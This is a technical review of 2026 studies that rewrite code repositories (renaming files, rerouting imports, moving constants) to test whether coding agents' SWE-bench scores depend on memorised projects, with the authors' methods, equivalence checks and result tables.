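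| `django/forms/boundfield.py` | `django/forms/matrix_echo_glyph_mk46.py` | `django/forms/boundfield/__init__.py` |

One of the rerouted imports in `flux_cinder_hh.py` reads `from proxy_4n108 import dep_ko4r22 as _lll_reit`. Nothing in that line suggests what it imports.

The example comes from a run in which GPT-5 explored the repository and wrote a summary for a second agent. GPT-5 found both wrappers and the file that each one loads. It also noted that `fields.py` imports `BoundField` and creates an instance of it in `get_bound_field()`. This is the relation that matters for the issue, and GPT-5 could follow it by name because the rewrites had not changed the class names or this link between project files. It listed the proxy modules under "Other unclear points" but recognised that they supplied utilities such as `deepcopy`.

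The new names may also give an agent an unintended clue. `flux_cinder_hh.py` looks out of place in a folder with modules called `fields`, `widgets` and `renderers`. Because RepoMirage rewrites mainly the area around the target files, an agent that lists the folder could suspect that the oddly named files matter before it has understood the issue. Decoys with equally odd names would weaken this clue, but they would still point to the right folder.

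### Editing the syntax tree instead of the text

Li and colleagues needed to make these changes to Python files automatically across hundreds of tasks. They mainly used LibCST, a Python library that represents a source file as a tree of its grammatical parts, because they considered rewriting by text patterns too unstable.

Text replacement could break Parcel. Suppose the tool replaces every `30` in `rates.py` with `_values["k_07"]`. This correctly changes `MAX_KILOS = 30`, but it also changes the error message "parcel over 30 kg". The new quotation marks end the message early, and Python can no longer read the file. Replacing every `re` with `_vx` would be worse, since it would also change `return`. A more careful search pattern would avoid both mistakes, but it would need new exceptions for every project.

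In a syntax tree, the number in `MAX_KILOS = 30` is an integer and the error message is a string, so the tool can replace the integer and leave the string alone. It can also change the name `re` in `re.match` without changing `return`, which the tree represents as a statement rather than a name.

Python's standard `ast` module builds syntax trees that drop comments and spacing. A file written from such a tree would lose its comments. This would add an unplanned difference between the original and the variant, which could matter because comments often explain what code is for. LibCST keeps every comment and space, so it can reproduce the original text exactly wherever the tool has made no edit.

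A syntax tree describes one file, not how other code uses that file, so it can't guarantee that the whole program behaves as before. For example, some programs load every Python file in a plug-in folder. If the target were in such a folder, the program would also load the decoys, even though no import line mentions them. Li and colleagues therefore also run each project's tests on the rewritten repository.

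## How do researchers check that the task is still the same?

Two programs are equivalent if every input produces the same result in both, including errors, saved files and anything else a user could observe. Researchers can't try every input, so they run a set of tests on both versions and require the same outcomes. These tests can miss errors. If Parcel's tests only price two orders that each weigh 2 kg, a faulty rewrite that changed the weight limit from 30 kg to 3 kg would pass.

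### What the official tests miss

SWE-bench's pass-to-pass tests cover only part of a project because the benchmark runs just the test files that the original pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all the developers' tests on three agents' patches that had passed the official SWE-bench Verified tests. On average, 7.8% failed. They then used GPT-4o mini to write new tests that would pass with either the agent's patch or the gold patch, but not both. These tests showed that 29.6% of the patches behaved differently from the gold patch. In a SymPy task about points in a plane, for example, the agent's patch switched off a check for imaginary coordinates in cases where the gold patch kept it, and no official test caught this.

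Those patches were supposed to change the program's behaviour, so a rewrite meant to preserve it should go wrong less often. But a rewrite must also meet a stricter standard. A patch can differ from the gold patch and still be a reasonable fix, whereas a rewrite that behaves differently from the original in any way is not equivalent to it.

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, asked six language models to simplify or speed up small Python programs, then ran the old and new versions on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs. Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the rewrites gave a different output from the original on at least one input. Of the 933 faulty rewrites, 202 passed all the tests that came with the programs. Assuming nearly all the correct rewrites also passed, about 7% of the passing rewrites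 were faulty. The programs came with only 3 to 21 tests each on average, and the models were older ones such as GPT-4o, so the share should be lower for a newer model and a well-tested project. The result matters most for Chen and colleagues' method, in which a language model rewrites the code near the bug.

A difference that no official test detects may not affect the score directly, because researchers use the same tests to score the agent's patch. It can still affect the agent, which may run its own scripts and the project's other tests. If the rewrite has introduced a second bug, the agent may use its steps trying to fix that bug instead of the assigned one.

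### Harmless-looking edits that change behaviour

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, wrote 14 small rewrites for Python code and found that the hard part was deciding where each one is safe. Reused names are one source of trouble:

```python
def latest(parcels):
    next = None
    for parcel in parcels:
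        next = parcel
    return next
```

One of their rewrites turns a `for` loop into a `while` loop that fetches each item with Python's built-in `next` function. Here the programmer has named a variable `next`, so the new loop would try to call `None` and crash.

Another rewrite swaps the two sides of an addition. This is safe for numbers, but a Python class can define its own `+`:

```python
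class Route:
    def __init__(self, stops):
        self.stops = stops
    def __add__(self, other):
        return Route(self.stops + other.stops)

trip = Route(["Lyon"]) + Route(["Turin"])
```

After the swap, the trip runs from Turin to Lyon.

Even code that never runs can matter, because a class can inspect its own attributes:

```python
class Delivery:
    def by_post(self):
        return 4.5
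    def by_courier(self):
        return 9.0
    def options(self):
        return [name for name in dir(self) if name.startswith("by_")]
```

If a rewrite adds an unused method called `by_weight` as a decoy, the shop will list a third delivery option.

Renaming a file can break code that reads its own path, which Python stores in `__file__`:

```python
# parcel/rates.py
from pathlib import Path
TABLE = Path(__file__).with_suffix(".csv")
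```

This line originally points to `rates.csv`. Renaming the file to `amber_quill_t7.py` makes the line point to `amber_quill_t7.csv`, which doesn't exist. The program fails only when it tries to open the missing CSV, so tests that never reach that step still pass.

Mahmud and colleagues make an edit only where they can establish from the code that it is safe. For example, they swap the sides of an addition only if a separate tool can infer that both have suitable types. They add no methods to classes that customise how Python looks up attributes, or to classes built on certain frameworks. These rules would still allow a method to be added to the `Delivery` class, which doesn't customise attribute lookup or use one of those frameworks.

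Rare mistakes matter because a single variant can contain thousands of edits. If each edit independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a variant with 3,000 edits would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰).

Many published rewrites can change what the code does. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, took 39 supposedly safe rewrites for C and C++ from the code of four earlier papers. They applied each one to real functions and inspected up to 20 results by hand. They found that 23 of the 39 changed what the code did in at least one case. One such case was enough to reject a rewrite, so this doesn't mean that most of the rewritten functions were wrong.

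### Testing each rewritten task

For every RepoMirage task, Li and colleagues rewrite the original repository and run the pass-to-pass tests. Separately, they apply the gold patch to the original repository, rewrite the result, and run the fail-to-pass tests.

Chen and colleagues call their set of rewrites SchrodingerRepo. Two of its four levels change the code on disk, by reordering definitions within a file or rewriting code near the fix. They keep a changed version only if the pass-to-pass tests pass and the fail-to-pass tests still fail, so that the bug remains for the agent to fix.

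| State of the rewritten repository | Tests | Required result | RepoMirage | SchrodingerRepo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the gold patch | Pass-to-pass | Pass | Yes | Yes |
| Without the gold patch | Fail-to-pass | Fail | No | Yes |
| With the gold patch | Fail-to-pass | Pass | Yes | No |
| With the gold patch | Pass-to-pass | Pass | No | No |

Li and colleagues apply the gold patch before the rewrite because the files it edits may not exist in the variant. Parcel's gold patch, for example, edits `parcel/rates.py`, which the variant does not have. Rewriting the patched repository produces `amber_quill_t7.py` with the line `if total >= _values["k_88"]:`. If the fail-to-pass tests pass on this version, a working fix is possible in the new layout. An agent could make this fix in the buggy variant by adding one character.

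This doesn't show that the agent has enough information to find that edit, or that the edit is as easy to make as before. It also tests only one form of the fix. An agent that remembers the original project might write a complete, corrected `parcel/rates.py`. Python looks for a folder called `rates` before a file called `rates.py`, so it would load the wrapper and ignore the new file, even though the same code would have passed in the original repository.

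SchrodingerRepo requires the bug to remain, which is useful because a language model asked to rewrite faulty code might fix it by accident. But a new bug can also make the fail-to-pass test fail. If the rewrite made `postage` crash on an order of exactly 60 euros, the test would still fail, and the variant would qualify as long as no pass-to-pass test used that amount. The agent would then have two bugs to fix. Running the fail-to-pass tests on a repaired version, as Li and colleagues do, could reveal the extra bug.

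Chen and colleagues also had people review 100 randomly chosen tasks at each level. The reviewers confirmed that the original and the variant posed the same problem and gave the agent equivalent information. Even with no faults in 100 samples, the true share of faulty tasks could be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence. People are also better at judging whether an issue has kept its meaning than at noticing a reused name such as `next` in a long file.

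The level that changes names and paths leaves the program untouched, but the translator between the agent and the repository could make mistakes. It changes only the names in a command's arguments or in any code the command contains. It records the substitutions it makes during the run and reverses only those. This should stop it from changing unrelated words, but it could still miss a path that a script assembles from fragments. The translator was built for command-line agents, and Chen and colleagues note that agents with code-editor tools may need further adaptation.

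### Testing the rewriting tool

Mahmud and colleagues tested their 14 rewrites in advance and did not check each variant. They ran each rewrite separately on three projects with large test suites: SymPy (12,994 tests), the SQL checker sqlfluff (10,060) and the array library xarray (19,917). They left the test files unchanged.

The study therefore ran nearly 43,000 tests on each rewrite, likely far more than the official list for a single SWE-bench task contains. However, its variants combine several rewrites, and many come from projects other than SymPy. A rewrite that is safe in SymPy may fail on an unusual class in Ansible, and two rewrites that are safe separately may interfere with each other. Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that the tests do not prove equivalence.

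Small error rates matter because the measured effects are also small. If a faulty rewrite made one variant in 50 impossible to solve, the average resolve rate would drop by up to two percentage points, about the size of several of the drops in the study. Running the official tests on every variant, as the other two studies do for changes on disk, would catch some of these faults.

Renaming identifiers on disk creates another problem, because the tests must use the new names as well. Drăgoi (2026), in *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, handles this for Java projects with a tool called CodeCocoon, which works in two passes:

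1. The tool renames about 900 identifiers in the original code, using names that a language model suggests, and saves each old and new name in a memory file.
2. It returns to the original code, adds the benchmark's new tests, and repeats the renaming with the saved names.

The two renamed copies are the same except that one includes a set of tests that matches the renamed code. If the second pass asked the model for new names, `postage` might become `shippingFee` in the code and `deliveryCost` in the tests, and every solution would fail.

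The Java compiler provides an extra check, because a project usually won't compile if CodeCocoon misses a reference to a renamed method. Python would raise an error only when it reached that line. The compiler can't check names that appear in database settings or other non-Java files, so CodeCocoon leaves many of those names unchanged. It also doesn't rename standard methods such as `toString`, or public methods that nothing in the project calls, since outside programs may use them.

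The agents' runs provide a further check. The code failed to compile in 78 runs, with 18 to 21 of these in each of the four versions (the original and three transformed ones). If the renaming had often damaged the projects, the transformed versions should have had more of these failures than the original. This is little evidence about untested behaviour in code that does compile, and Drăgoi accepts that passing the tests is only a proxy for a correct solution. Most of the tasks he analysed have 100 to 400 tests.

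### When the issue and the code use different names

Rewriting a repository can change the task even if the program stays the same, because the agent also works from the issue. RepoMirage doesn't change the issue, and module names such as `parcel.rates` still work. But if Parcel's issue included a traceback ending in `parcel/rates.py`, that path would now point to a file that doesn't exist. The agent would first have to discover that the path is out of date, which it wouldn't have to do if the issue gave no path. This could affect the many Verified issues that give a target file's path.

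Drăgoi has GPT-5 mini update the issue using the memory file. The model also updates a description of any new classes and methods that the tests expect, which the agent receives with the issue. Mistakes in this description could lead the agent to use names that the tests don't expect. Of the 78 runs that did not compile, 46 failed because the agent gave a new class or method the wrong name. Since the failures were about as common on the original tasks, the updated descriptions probably weren't the main cause.

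SchrodingerRepo's translator applies the same mapping to the issue and the code, so the two should agree. In one Django task, the issue concerns a method that Django generates under the pattern `get_FOO_display()`, which becomes `render_%s_label` in the translated code. The agent can match the translated issue to the translated code, but it can no longer look up the method in Django's documentation by its new name.

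Another level of SchrodingerRepo rewords the issue. One language model paraphrases and reorders the text and removes details that seem unnecessary, including some identifiers. A second model checks that nothing essential is missing, and an engineer reviews the result. Parcel's issue could lose the name `parcel.rates` and still describe the bug, but without the words "exactly 60 euros", an agent might be unable to identify which comparison to change.

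Mahmud and colleagues largely avoid the problem because they rename only local variables, not the files, functions and classes that issues tend to mention.

### Carrying the patch back for scoring

When an agent edits a rewritten repository, its patch may change files that don't exist in the original. RepoMirage can score the patch in the rewritten repository because the official tests' imports still work there.

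SchrodingerRepo brings the result back to the original repository. Its evaluator ignores any patch text the agent prints and compares the final files with the originals:

Submission = ⋃ Diff(b_f, r′_f), for every file f that differs from the original

Here b_f is the original content of file f, and r′_f is its content after the rewrite and the agent's edits. Suppose the rewrite moved two functions in Parcel and the agent then changed `>` to `>=`. The submitted patch would both move the functions and fix the comparison. Applying it to the original repository recreates the files as the agent left them, so the tests check the rewrite and the fix together. If the rewrite introduced a fault that the tests detect and the agent did not repair, it would count against the agent.

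CodeCocoon applies the agent's patch to the renamed code and then adds the renamed tests. This can fail if the agent has edited the same lines of a test file. Drăgoi excluded from the results the 82 of 1,960 runs that did not complete the evaluation, some because of such conflicts. Excluding them is reasonable if the losses were similar for the original and transformed versions, but it could distort the comparison if the agents edited tests more often in one version.

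## How much do agents lose when imports are rerouted and target files renamed?

Li and colleagues tested eight models on the SWE-bench Verified issues, using both the original repositories and versions with all three rewrites applied, a set they call RepoMirage-Perturb. On average, the models resolved 66.80% of issues in the original repositories and 49.78% in the rewritten ones, and every model did worse in the rewritten ones.

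Each model ran in mini-SWE-agent with the same prompt, default sampling settings and a limit of 250 steps per issue.

| Model | Resolved, original | Resolved, rewritten | Drop in percentage points | Relative drop | Files opened, original | Files opened, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4% | 18.2% | 20.2 | 52.6% | 1.69 | 7.10 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 49.0% | 16.0 | 24.6% | 2.83 | 7.04 |
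| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.6% | 54.4% | 16.2 | 22.9% | 17.32 | 24.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2% | 63.2% | 12.0 | 16.0% | 2.20 | 6.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.0% | 52.0% | 18.0 | 25.7% | 4.66 | 14.32 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 78.2% | 65.4% | 12.8 | 16.4% | 2.24 | 6.92 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 69.2% | 42.6% | 26.6 | 38.4% | 4.66 | 26.90 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 67.8% | 53.4% | 14.4 | 21.2% | 2.52 | 11.90 |
| Mean | 66.8% | 49.8% | 17.0 | 27% | 4.77 | 13.24 |

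The drop in percentage points is the share of all issues that a model no longer resolves, minus the share it newly resolves. The relative drop is that figure divided by the model's original score. GPT-4.1 had the largest relative drop because it started so low that a 20.2-point drop meant losing more than half of its successes. Qwen3-Coder-Next dropped further, by 26.6 points, but kept a larger share of its original score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost the least on both measures, and MiniMax-M2.7 had the highest score before and after the rewrite.

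The models also opened nearly three times as many files. Li and colleagues take this as confirmation that an agent must read more code to solve an issue in a rewritten repository. But some increase is almost inevitable because the rewrites add files. In the Parcel example, an agent that needed only `rates.py` before might now open six files (the wrapper, the renamed file, two JSON files and two decoys) before opening any proxies. Four of the eight models averaged about seven files in the rewritten repositories, so they may have opened little beyond the target and the files the experimenters had put around it.

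Opening eight more files should use only a small part of a 250-step budget, so the step limit probably caused few of the failures. Qwen3-Coder-Next may be an exception, because it opened 22 more files on average and also lost the most points.

### How stable are the original scores?

Another organisation's results give some idea of how much these scores vary from one set of runs to another. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) is a leaderboard that also uses mini-SWE-agent, and it includes five of the eight models on the unmodified benchmark:

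| Model | Li and colleagues | Vals AI | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 69.0% | +4.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.6% | 78.8% | +8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2% | 77.4% | +2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.0% | 67.6% | −2.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 78.2% | 73.8% | −4.4 |

The two sets of runs may differ in their settings. Vals AI raises each model's output limit to the highest value available, and its Gemini entry is a preview version. The scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, has also changed. Version 1 extracts commands from the model's text, while version 2 has the model issue them through a tool-calling interface, so SWE-bench's maintainers warn that results from the two versions aren't necessarily comparable.

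Li and colleagues held their own set-up fixed, so differences of this kind don't explain why all eight models did worse on the rewritten repositories, but they do make the order of the models less certain. Subtracting the rewritten scores from Vals AI's baselines instead raises Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss from 16.2 points to 24.4 and lowers MiniMax-M2.7's from 12.8 to 8.4. This isn't a proper comparison, since it mixes two sets of runs, but it shows how much a model's apparent loss depends on its baseline. The average drop of 17 points is much more secure than the claim that Claude Sonnet 4.6 loses less than MiniMax-M2.7, which rests on a difference of 0.8 points.

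### One rewrite at a time

Li and colleagues also tested each change separately. Rerouting imports, renaming target files (with decoys) and moving constants each lowered the resolve rate. Combining all three lowered it further than any one did alone.

They conclude that agents benefit from all three kinds of cue and that the rewrites target "complementary aspects" of reasoning about a repository. The second conclusion needs more support. Three rewrites together add more files and more unfamiliar code than one, so we would expect them to hurt agents' performance more even if they all hurt it in the same way.

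The result for imports is the most surprising, because the proxy chains hide only the names of outside libraries, which should seldom make the faulty file harder to find. The rewrite may instead make the repair harder. In Parcel's variant, the pattern-matching module is named `_vx`, so a fix that calls `re.match` will crash unless the agent also imports `re`. An agent could also waste effort on the proxy files because they look suspicious. Either problem would lower the resolve rate even if the agent had not used the import line to find the bug.

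The ablation also combines renaming a file and adding decoys in one rewrite. An agent might fail because it can no longer match the file name to the issue, or because it finds three nearly identical files and edits the wrong one. Distinguishing these causes would require renaming the files without adding decoys.

### Four tasks in the rewritten repositories

In RepoMirage-Extend, the second part of the study, Li and colleagues used the rewritten repositories to set tasks that depend directly on the new structure. They assigned each of the 500 issues to one of four tasks. Issues whose gold patches change several files kept their original purpose. They divided the rest among three new tasks by each issue's most prominent structural feature, while keeping the groups about equal in size.

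**Multi-file repair (70 issues).** The agent tries to resolve the original issue in the rewritten repository and succeeds if the official tests pass. *PatchRecall* (2026) reports that most Verified fixes change a single file and none changes ten or more, so this group is small.

In the 144 **proxy-chain completion** issues, the researchers empty files in the middle of several proxy chains and ask the agent to restore them. If they empty `proxy_h92.py` in Parcel, for example, the file above it still imports `dep_z5` and the file below it still exports `re` as `dep_b1`, so the missing line is `from proxy_n35 import dep_b1 as dep_z5`. If they also empty a file in the chain for `math`, the agent has to work out which of the remaining imports and exports belong to the same chain, which it can do by noticing that the target file calls `_vx.match` and `_ku.ceil`. The checker looks at which modules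 the target file ends up with, so the agent could also skip the rest of the chain and write `import re as dep_z5`.

For runtime-target identification (142 issues), the researchers remove the name of the real file from the wrapper package, and the agent must restore it. In Parcel, it would have to choose between `amber_quill_t7.py` and the two decoys by reading them closely or by loading each one and testing what it does.

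In **missing-constant recovery** (144 issues), the researchers erase some of the keys in the JSON files but leave the values. The agent must work out which value belongs to which key from how the code uses them. If the keys for Parcel's weight limit and its price per kilo were missing, an agent could easily tell that 30 is the limit and 0.8 is the price.

The table below shows the models' scores on these tasks. The first column of scores is for the 70 multi-file issues in the original repositories.

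| Model | Multi-file repair, original | Multi-file repair, rewritten | Proxy chain | Runtime target | Missing constant | All Extend tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.0% | 2.9% | 4.2% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5 | 31.4% | 25.7% | 11.1% | 35.9% | 36.8% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.6% | 14.3% | 22.2% | 43.7% | 71.5% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.4% | 15.7% | 36.8% | 30.3% | 23.6% | 28.2% |
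| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35.7% | 20.0% | 11.8% | 59.9% | 57.6% | 39.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 45.7% | 22.9% | 7.6% | 26.8% | 6.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 44.3% | 17.1% | 29.2% | 7.0% | 34.0% | 22.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31.4% | 24.3% | 14.6% | 19.0% | 38.9% | 24.2% |
| Mean | 34.82% | 17.86% | 17.19% | 28.26% | 33.94% | 25.25% |

The three new tasks have definite answers, so the low scores are real failures, but some may have causes other than misunderstanding the repository. The prompt lists the files the agent may change, and the checker rejects a submission that changes any others. An agent could restore a proxy chain correctly and still fail because it also tidied up a neighbouring file. This rule may have affected the lowest scores. Qwen3-Coder-Next identified the runtime target in only 7.0% of tasks, and picking a file at random would do better unless there were more than a dozen candidates.

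Some of the missing constants may also be impossible to work out from the code. Before erasing anything, Li and colleagues confirm that the complete version passes the checker. This shows that a correct answer exists, but not that the remaining evidence is enough to identify it. If the two missing keys in Parcel were those for the base fee and the price per kilo, the code would make equal sense with 4.5 and 0.8 either way round. The agent would need a test or documentation that gave an actual price.

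### The fall from 66.8% to 25.3%

In the study's best-known result, reported in its abstract, average performance "declines from 66.8% in the original setting to 25.3%". The second figure is the mean over all the Extend tasks. This decline can be misread as a fall in the share of bugs that agents can fix. A blog post for users of coding agents, *RepoMirage and the Repository Context Reasoning Gap* (2026), presents both figures as resolve rates, with the lower one for the hardest tasks.

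But in 430 of the 500 Extend tasks, the agent has to rebuild part of the scaffolding that the experimenters added to the repository, rather than fix the bug. These tasks also specify which files to edit, so the agent doesn't have to find where to make a change, as it would in ordinary repair. The 25.3% therefore mostly measures success at three kinds of rebuilding task and isn't directly comparable to the 66.8%, which measures bug fixing. The rebuilding tasks have no baseline of their own, because an ordinary repository has no proxy chain to complete.

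RepoMirage-Perturb separates the effect of the new layout from the effect of the new tasks. When the repositories changed but the tasks stayed the same, the mean fell 17.0 points, from 66.8% to 49.8%. It fell another 24.5 points when the tasks changed too.

The clearest case is MiniMax-M2.7, which fixed 65.4% of the bugs in the rewritten repositories, more than any other model, but completed only 14.8% of the Extend tasks. It could evidently repair most of these programs without being able to reconstruct their proxy chains or lost JSON keys. Li and colleagues conclude from this mismatch that Extend measures "a distinct capability beyond producing a passing patch". That seems right, so one score should not be subtracted from the other.

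Only the multi-file issues allow a direct comparison, because they keep both the original task and the original tests. On these issues, each of the eight models made 70 attempts per condition, and the mean success rate fell from 34.8% in the original repositories (195 of 560 attempts) to 17.9% in the rewritten ones (100 of 560).

The success rate fell by 17.0 percentage points both on the multi-file issues and over all 500 issues. If the multi-file results in the Perturb runs were similar to those in Extend, the models' average on the other 430 issues must have fallen from about 72% to about 55%, also 17 points. The rewrites therefore seem to have prevented as many successes per hundred issues when the fix was in one file as when it was spread over several. The relative drop was larger on multi-file issues, almost half compared with about a quarter overall, because the models solved so few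 of them to begin with.

The results for individual models on these 70 issues are less informative. GPT-5 fell from 22 successes to 18 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 29 to 11, although Sonnet lost less than GPT-5 over the full set. With so few issues, some of that contrast could be due to chance.

### An earlier version and newer models

The first version of RepoMirage, which Li and colleagues presented at a workshop, used 158 Verified tasks and changed the prompts as well as the repositories. GPT-4o's resolve rate fell from 32.91% (52 tasks) to 7.59% (12 tasks). This 77% relative loss is larger than any in RepoMirage-Perturb, but the model was older and the changed prompts could account for part of the drop.

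The newest of the eight models in the later study, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, came out in April 2026. No RepoMirage results appear to have been published for the stronger models released since. Chen and colleagues' September 2026 test is the closest substitute, though it uses different rewrites.

On the original benchmark, newer models score far higher than these eight. By September 2026, Vals AI had measured Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, and had stopped testing new releases because scores had little room left to rise. Scores are lower with a different scaffold, GitHub's Copilot command-line agent, for which *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) reports 87.2% for Claude Opus 5, 89.4% for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and 84.4% for GPT-6 Astra.

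We can't infer from these scores how the same models would do after a rewrite. A stronger model may be better at tracing a wrapper to the file it loads, which would make the drop smaller. It may also remember more of the benchmark. OpenAI's reviewers found serious flaws in about 82 of the Verified tasks. A model that fails only 15 of the 500 tasks must have passed at least 67 of those 82, which would be easier if it had seen the fixes. A model that remembered a fix could still write it after finding the renamed file.

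## What happens when names change throughout the repository?

RepoMirage renames the target files but leaves most other names in the project as they were. Two studies from 2026 renamed far more and got different results. Chen and colleagues renamed paths, classes and functions throughout Python repositories, and three models' issue resolution rates fell by 6.0 to 7.4 percentage points. Drăgoi renamed about 900 identifiers per task in Java projects and found no clear drop in performance for either Claude Code or Codex.

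### The four levels of SchrodingerRepo

SchrodingerRepo makes four kinds of change, which Chen and colleagues call levels. They tested each level separately and all four together.

1. Level 1 rewords the issue.
2. Level 2 renames the project's paths and symbols.
3. Level 3 changes the order of functions, classes and methods within a file.
4. Level 4 rewrites the code near the fix.

Python runs a file from top to bottom, so definitions can't be reordered freely. If a function in Parcel had the default argument `fee=flat_fee()`, Python would call `flat_fee` while defining that function, so `flat_fee` would have to be defined first. A call inside a function's body doesn't restrict the order in this way, because Python runs it later. SchrodingerRepo builds a graph of these constraints and picks a random order that satisfies them. Statements that can't safely move stay where they are, and definitions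 never move past them.

For Level 4, a language model restates the faulty code in a different form without fixing it. The end of Parcel's `postage` function could become:

```python
    delivery = 0 if total > 60 else BASE_FEE + PER_KILO * kilos
    return delivery + surcharge(country)
```

This returns the same amounts as before, including the wrong one for an order of exactly 60 euros.

To save computing time, Chen and colleagues reordered only the files that the gold patch changes, and rewrote only the code the patch affects. The renaming covered the whole repository, so we would expect it to have a larger effect even if the agent relied on names no more than on order or coding style.

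### How the agent sees invented names

Before the agent starts, SchrodingerRepo builds a dictionary of new names for those that the project defines, such as its classes, functions and module-level variables. It leaves out names that belong to Python or to outside libraries. The tool splits each name into words and replaces each word, keeping the original style of capitals and underscores. For example, `QuerySet`, the Django class for database queries, splits into `Query` and `Set`, which become `Ledger` and `Suite`, so the agent sees `LedgerSuite`. Any other name that contains `Query` can use `Ledger` too. A number called a random seed determines the replacements, so the tool can produce several versions of a repository by changing the seed and recreate any of them by reusing it.

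The translator then uses this dictionary to convert the agent's commands into real names and the output back into invented ones. Suppose the dictionary for Parcel turns `parcel` into `harbor`, `rates` into `gauges` and `postage` into `beacon`. A search would then work like this:

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| The agent types | `grep -rn "def beacon" harbor/` |
| The translator runs | `grep -rn "def postage" parcel/` |
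| The search returns | `parcel/rates.py:10:def postage(total, weight, country):` |
| The agent sees | `harbor/gauges.py:10:def beacon(total, weight, country):` |

The issue is translated too, so an agent that reads `harbor.gauges` in Parcel's issue can go straight to `harbor/gauges.py`. The agent can therefore still match names in the issue to names in the code, a strategy that RepoMirage disrupts.

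A lower score after Level 2 therefore probably has some other cause. The new names may prevent the model from using what it remembers about the project. They may also give it less information about what the code does, since the name `beacon` gives no hint that the code calculates postage.

The translator may not completely prevent agents from using their memory of the original repository. In one Django task, the agent sees the folder `django/db/models/fields` as `working_repository/storage_engine/object_models/entries`. Chen and colleagues do not indicate that the translator blocks real names, so an agent that remembered the original path and typed it might still reach the file.

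### Results on SWE-bench Verified

Chen and colleagues ran the models in mini-SWE-agent, with up to 250 actions per issue. They made three versions of each task at each level, using different seeds, and reported average resolve rates. The changes in brackets are in percentage points.

| Version | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% | 56.7% |
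| Issue reworded | 44.6% (0.0) | 46.8% (0.0) | 70.8% (−2.0) | – |
| Names changed | 37.2% (−7.4) | 40.4% (−6.4) | 66.8% (−6.0) | – |
| Definitions reordered | 43.0% (−1.6) | 43.4% (−3.4) | 72.0% (−0.8) | – |
| Local code rewritten | 43.4% (−1.2) | 44.6% (−2.2) | 70.0% (−2.8) | – |
| All four changes | 36.2% (−8.4) | 35.6% (−11.2) | 66.8% (−6.0) | 42.3% (−14.4) |

Renaming lowered scores more than any other single change for all three models tested by level. GPT-5.1 had resolved 223 issues and resolved 37 fewer after the renaming. Rewording the issue made no difference to the two GPT models and lowered DeepSeek-v4-Flash's score by 2.0 points, which was not statistically significant.

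Chen and colleagues conclude from the combined results that familiarity is "distributed across multiple levels of repository presentation" and not concentrated in names. Only GPT-5.4-mini's results offer much support for this. It lost 6.4 points from renaming alone and 11.2 from all four changes. For GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, renaming accounts for nearly all of the combined drop. Adding the other three changes lowered GPT-5.1's score by just one more point and didn't lower DeepSeek-v4-Flash's any further.

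The largest drop is 14.4 points, for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. To limit costs, the researchers ran this model only on the 300 issues for which their recall test had found the strongest evidence of leakage. We would expect a large drop on those issues if the rewrites interfere with memory. But the model could also be unusually sensitive to unfamiliar code, and we can't tell without its results on the other 200 issues. Across the three models that attempted all 500 issues, the combined drop ranges from 6.0 to 11.2 points.

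The two GPT models also started from surprisingly low scores. GPT-5, an older model than GPT-5.1, resolved 65.0% of the same issues in Li and colleagues' runs with mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.1 wrote only about 2,200 tokens per issue on the original repositories, compared with 14,500 for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, so it probably did little written reasoning. After renaming, GPT-5.1 lost 17% of its original successes and GPT-5.4-mini lost 14%, compared with 8% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. The GPT models might lose less if their settings let them reason for longer.

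The averages also look odd because all 15 scores for the rewritten versions in the first three columns correspond to a whole number of issues out of 500. Averages over three runs would usually include fractions, such as 186⅓ issues. The table may show averages rounded to whole issues, or it may show single runs. If it shows single runs, the smaller differences are less reliable than they appear.

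### Answering questions about a repository

Chen and colleagues also used SWE-QA, a benchmark of questions about how a repository works. They chose 48 questions about each of three Python projects: Conan, a package manager for C and C++; Reflex, a framework for web apps; and Streamlink, a tool for playing online video streams. The agent has to find and explain the relevant code but doesn't have to repair anything. The benchmark scores the quality of the agent's answers.

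| Version | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.35 | 72.97 |
| Question reworded | 70.32 (−0.03) | 73.05 (+0.08) |
| Names changed | 66.40 (−3.95) | 72.52 (−0.45) |
| Definitions reordered | 69.30 (−1.05) | 72.91 (−0.06) |
| Local code rewritten | 69.50 (−0.85) | 73.01 (+0.04) |
| All four changes | 65.71 (−4.64) | 72.42 (−0.55) |

Most of GPT-5.4-mini's loss again comes from renaming. DeepSeek-v4-Flash's score hardly changed, although the model took about 40% more actions with the new names. The paper's conclusion gives the range of losses as 0.75 to 4.64 points, but the smaller loss is 0.55 points when calculated from the scores in its table.

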